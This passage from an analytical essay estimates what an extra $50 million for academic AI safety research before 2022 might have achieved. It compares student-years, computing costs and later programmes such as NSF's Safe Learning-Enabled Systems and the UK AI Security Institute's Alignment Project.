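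r could be higher or lower. Six of the 37 projects dealt with policy and strategy, and without them the share is 13 of 31, which raises the 32 student-years to 38. Many of the 2015 grants were also too small to pay for a student, and a grant that covers most of a PhD might more often change what a group works on. But r could also be lower, because the panel had already chosen the best 37 of about 300 applications, and extra money would have gone to proposals further down the list or to professors who had not thought of applying.

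The result looks less meagre next to the amount of safety research that existed. If two redirected student-years produced one paper at a main conference, the 158 student-years would produce 79 papers and the 49 would produce 24. Those conferences accepted 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021 by the strict count. Many of the new papers would have been on reliability or robustness and would not have qualified for that count. Still, the field was so small that even an inefficient programme could have enlarged it noticeably.

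### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts students' time only while a grant pays for it. Someone who began a PhD on robustness in 2018 would have finished in about 2023 and could have worked on language models ever since, whatever the thesis was about. If r is 35%, the money trains about 32 people who spend a whole PhD on safety, and if it is 11%, about 10. (These match the figures for useful student-years only because a PhD lasts five years and k is a fifth.)

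Those people might have been worth more than their student papers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by early 2025 technical safety work was limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a shortage of useful research approaches. A few dozen researchers with several years' experience would have eased the talent shortage. However, some of them would have moved into safety after ChatGPT without a grant, so for them the grant should get credit only for the extra years they spent in the field.

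The effect of funding on the field's reputation is harder to estimate. The 2017 review credited the 2015 call with making safety research more legitimate and prompting researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might do. But Open Philanthropy's staff thought their $1.2 million had added relatively little to these benefits, because the call would have gone ahead without it. The first grants in a new field may improve its reputation much more than later grants of the same size.

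Rare successes are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose each useful student-year had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of producing a method as widely used as DPO. The chance of at least one such result would be 28% with 32 student-years and 10% with 10. If the chance per student-year were 0.1%, these would fall to 3% and 1%. One such method could be worth more than all the other papers together, so anyone who believes the 1% figure has a good reason to fund many students, even though most will have little effect.

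The example Coefficient Giving chose began as a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, not in a professor's laboratory. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave the project $250,000, half of one percent of $50 million, and it became MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. MATS started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter as chief executive, mentioned that his wife had recently joined the MATS staff.

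MATS shows that a small early grant can lead to a large program, but Berger chose it as an example after it had succeeded. It also admits only 4–7% of applicants, so, as with the PhD fellows, many of those it accepts would probably have found another way into the field.

The formula has no term for harm either, such as the chance that extra work on human feedback would have led to more capable AI sooner.

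### How long a grant takes to produce a paper

American departments usually choose PhD students in winter for the following autumn. A professor who receives a grant in spring therefore waits about a year and a half for a new student to arrive. If the student then needs two years to publish a first paper, which is an assumption but a fairly ordinary pace, the dates are as follows:

| Grant awarded, spring | New student starts | First paper | PhD finished |
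|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Autumn 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
| 2017 | Autumn 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
| 2018 | Autumn 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
| 2019 | Autumn 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
| 2020 | Autumn 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
| 2021 | Autumn 2022 | 2024 | 2027 |

On this schedule, a grant had to start by spring 2019 for its new students to publish anything by the end of 2022. Only the 2016 grants would have produced finished PhDs by then. Open Philanthropy could hardly have made many grants in spring 2019, since it was still working out what to fund.

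A professor can move faster by giving the new topic to a student already in the group, who knows the methods and might publish within a year or so. But a student with half a thesis on something else also has the strongest reason to keep the old project and describe it as safety work.

Language models shorten the useful period further. If the $50 million had been spread evenly over the six years, it would have paid for 75 students at a time. Even if professors had filled every place at once, this is how much of their time would have been left after each model became available for download:

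| Model | Student-years left before the end of 2021 | Share of the 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Small version of GPT-2, February 2019 | About 215 | 48% |
| Full GPT-2, November 2019 | About 160 | 36% |
| GPT-J, June 2021 | About 40 | 9% |

These figures also help check k. If only work on the full GPT-2 or something better had carried over, k could not have been more than 36%. For k to reach a fifth, more than half of the redirected students still at work after November 2019 would have had to choose language models. That seems a lot, given how few safety papers of any kind appeared in those years. A fifth is realistic only if some work on other systems also carried over. Some of it did, including early research on learning from people's preferences and the habit of testing defences against informed attackers.

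A funder could instead have waited and spent the whole sum in 2020 and 2021. It would have had to support 225 students at once, nearly four times as many as all the actual programmes could have paid for in an average year. The students would all have had language models to work on, but being new, they would have published almost nothing before 2023.

### What a different $50 million could have bought

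From 2019 on, a funder that took seriously the possibility of advanced AI arriving early could have spent less on students and more on computing power, engineers, access to the best models, and people to judge the models' answers.

Computing would have been cheaper than the size of the models suggests. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which required roughly 1.4 × 10²² operations. If a good 2021 chip performed 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, training would have taken about 40,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, that is $160,000, or the cost of a student for about 17 months.

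The same arithmetic for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, gives about $3.5 million. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed attempts and data, and it assumes chips that became available to rent only in late 2020. Still, it suggests that philanthropists could have paid for a model of GPT-3's size that academics were free to examine and retrain. But releasing the model would also have given it to people with no interest in safety, a serious objection for a funder worried about dangerous AI.

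Human judgments would have been affordable too. If each comparison took five minutes and the rater earned $20 an hour, rating a set as large as the 170,000 Anthropic dialogues that the DPO researchers used would cost about $283,000. This is an illustrative estimate, not what Anthropic paid.

A portfolio built along these lines might have looked like this:

| Purchase | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
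| 180 student-years | $111,000 each | $20.0 million |
| 40 engineer-years | $250,000 each | $10.0 million |
| 20 sets of human comparisons | $283,000 each | $5.7 million |
| Computing and paid access to models | One training run the size of GPT-3's and about 50 the size of GPT-J's, or the equivalent | $12.0 million |
| 92 planning grants | $25,000 each, as Liang received | $2.3 million |

It pays for only 180 student-years instead of 450. To match the 32 useful student-years in the better case of the first estimate, the students would have had to spend about 18% of their time on safety problems that mattered for language models, compared with 7% in that estimate. This should have been achievable, because the funder would have chosen projects on that subject and the equipment would have been of little use for anything else. The work of the engineers and the datasets would have been additional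 benefits. Other groups could also have reused the data, whereas a stipend helps one student.

This portfolio depends on hindsight. In 2016 nobody could have bought access to GPT-2, and a funder with $50 million had no special reason to hold most of it back for three years. Open Philanthropy did try to plan for powerful AI arriving early. It chose the suggested topics for its PhD fellowship by imagining that people would build powerful systems with the methods that were then most common. In 2018 that pointed to deep learning in general, including image classifiers and game-playing programs as much as language models. By 2020 it pointed more clearly to language models, and that is when one could most reasonably have expected the funder to change what it bought.

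### Whether long timelines held the funder back

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's funding followed two mistaken beliefs: that AGI was most likely 30 years or more away, and that the chance of AI ruining humanity's future was below 10%. His main example of the first was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median of about 30 years. He asked insiders for evidence that people who expected AGI sooner had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

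A former researcher at Russell's centre agreed that those figures roughly described the organisation in 2020, but did not think they had made much difference to technical grants. People who expect AGI in 30 years still prefer to plan for it arriving sooner, because they can do more about that case. The researcher had once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion, and the person refused for fear that grantees would adapt their views to the funder's.

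Another commenter believed that most safety money had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, and cited the weight Karnofsky gave to a twenty-year timeline in 2016. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that researchers learn what their funder wants to hear, and that a funder who calls the danger distant will get papers that do more harm than good.

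The replies are more convincing on the charge about motives than on the question of speed. Four-year grants and five-year fellowships are sensible preparation for AI that might arrive in 15 or 20 years. A funder who thought it might arrive in five would have put more money into engineers and experiments that could start at once. Shorter timelines would probably have changed what Open Philanthropy funded, even if they would not have changed which scenarios it worried about. But they would not have given academics earlier access to language models, which reached them only in the second half of the period.

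### Reasons to expect little from more money

Relabelling would probably have become more common as the budget grew, because Open Philanthropy had so few people to check proposals. According to the 2017 review, Howie Lempel, the program officer who handled the 2015 grant, thought that taking part in the call had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the substantial time he spent. Another $50 million without more staff would have meant either less scrutiny of each grant or larger grants to professors the staff already knew.

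Safety research later grew mostly through people with no link to the specialist funders, which also makes the extra money look less important. If most academics were waiting for systems that visibly misbehaved, a grant in 2018 could have brought a few of them in early, but the rest would have come about when they did. Yudkowsky likewise thought that ChatGPT, not Open Philanthropy, had broken the deadlock.

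A University of Amsterdam PhD student predicted this growth in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, expecting public interest to bring in both academics and ordinary research funders. The student advised specialist funders to consider work that academia would not cover. One commenter went further, saying these funders should usually refuse projects that could win an ordinary academic grant. By that rule, much of the money for robustness research before 2022 was poorly spent, since DARPA was already paying for similar work, and extra money would have done more for research on scalable oversight or deception.

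The same commenter expected most academic safety research to address near-term problems, and some of it to speed up capabilities by accident, but guessed that 0.05% might prove critical for the hardest alignment problems. No data supports this guess, but it illustrates why the question is hard to settle with averages. That share would be one paper in 2,000, and a funder would have had to pay for the other 1,999 as well or identify the critical one in advance.

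### What later programmes suggest

Three larger programmes have since tested how academics respond to safety money, though under very different conditions.

| Programme | Call opened | Applications | Awards | Money | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | Not stated | 11 in the first round | $10.9 million in the first round | About $1 million on average |
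| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call | Early 2025 | Not stated | Not stated separately | About $40 million planned | $50,000 to $5 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | July 2025 | More than 800 | 60 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million |

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals only three months after ChatGPT came out, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, which the NSF passed on to researchers. This arrangement avoided the shortage of staff by relying on the NSF's reviewers and its standing among academics.

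Most of the money went to other kinds of AI. Of the 11 projects NSF announced in the first round, eight deal with robots, vehicles, power systems, reinforcement learning or similar autonomous systems. The University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations, and researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked mainly on power systems. A ninth project, at Wisconsin, is about detecting unfamiliar data. Only two are clearly about systems that generate text or other content: one at Harvard, whose description mentions ChatGPT, and one at UCLA and Illinois.

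Two out of 11 is 18%, close to the value assumed for k. The sample is tiny, and methods from the other projects may turn out to be useful for language models. But this was a general call for safe AI in 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known. A similar call in 2017 would probably have attracted even less work on language models. Commenters on the Amsterdam student's post had expected new academic money to have a similar result, with some of it going to traditional hazard analysis for machines that now contain AI.

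Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was much closer to the alternative portfolio. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas, almost all of which concerned language models or the inside of neural networks. It offered to pay for computing, access to the best models and the services of companies that collect human data. New professors could apply for money to start a laboratory. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which the staff expected to answer within two weeks. The staff described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand.

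Demand seems to have been high. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and it credited the call with contributing to the increase. Those totals include grants outside the call and grants to people outside universities, so the amount that went to academics is unclear. Still, the totals show that a funder with a bigger team and a faster approval process could find far more projects it wanted to support than Favaloro's colleagues had found not long before.

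The best figures on applicants come from the Alignment Project. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed the full proposals. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the funding. About one in 13 applicants won a grant, compared with one in eight in 2015.

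It also drew in other disciplines. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives might keep an AI system under control, and how much it should remember. But two of the three projects the institute chose as examples involve people Open Philanthropy had funded earlier. One comes from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, and the other from Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Ganguli, who is on the list for the 2021 call, is now working on ways to make training outcomes more predictable. This fits the argument that early grants prepare people for later ones, although both Bengio and Ganguli were leading researchers before any safety funder supported them.

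Grantees also received computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers. When it announced the awards, the institute said that applications for another round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's later page, *The Alignment Project*, says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. That change would matter to a professor deciding whether to take on a student for five years.

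These figures cover applications and money. They do not yet show what the grants produced or how many winners would have done similar work without them, so they cannot provide a better value for r. Strong demand in 2025 also does not prove that there was strong demand in 2018, because by 2025 applicants had capable models to experiment on, reviewers who understood the subject, and many earlier papers to build on.

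### The funder's own verdict

Coefficient Giving has said that it spent too slowly, but it was referring mainly to a later period. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called the roughly $50 million committed to technical safety research in 2024 too little and said the organisation was catching up. He said the delay was mainly because it had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed by the returns on its past technical safety grants. He also thought the staff had been too slow to see that progress in AI was making such research more valuable, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

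Berger did not say which past grants had disappointed the staff, but they must have included some made before 2022. His admission therefore gives little support to spending more on the same kinds of grant before good models existed, though it does support spending more afterwards. Spending has also grown. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's spending on all AI safety work at $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026, a rate at which $50 million would last about 18 days.

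Berger judged the early grants more favorably in his letter of March 2026. He wrote that a lack of talent and strategic clarity had held the work back at first, and that the benefits of early funding had compounded. More money could not have brought much clarity before anyone had a capable language model to study, but it could have trained more people, and Coefficient Giving was still short of them in 2025.
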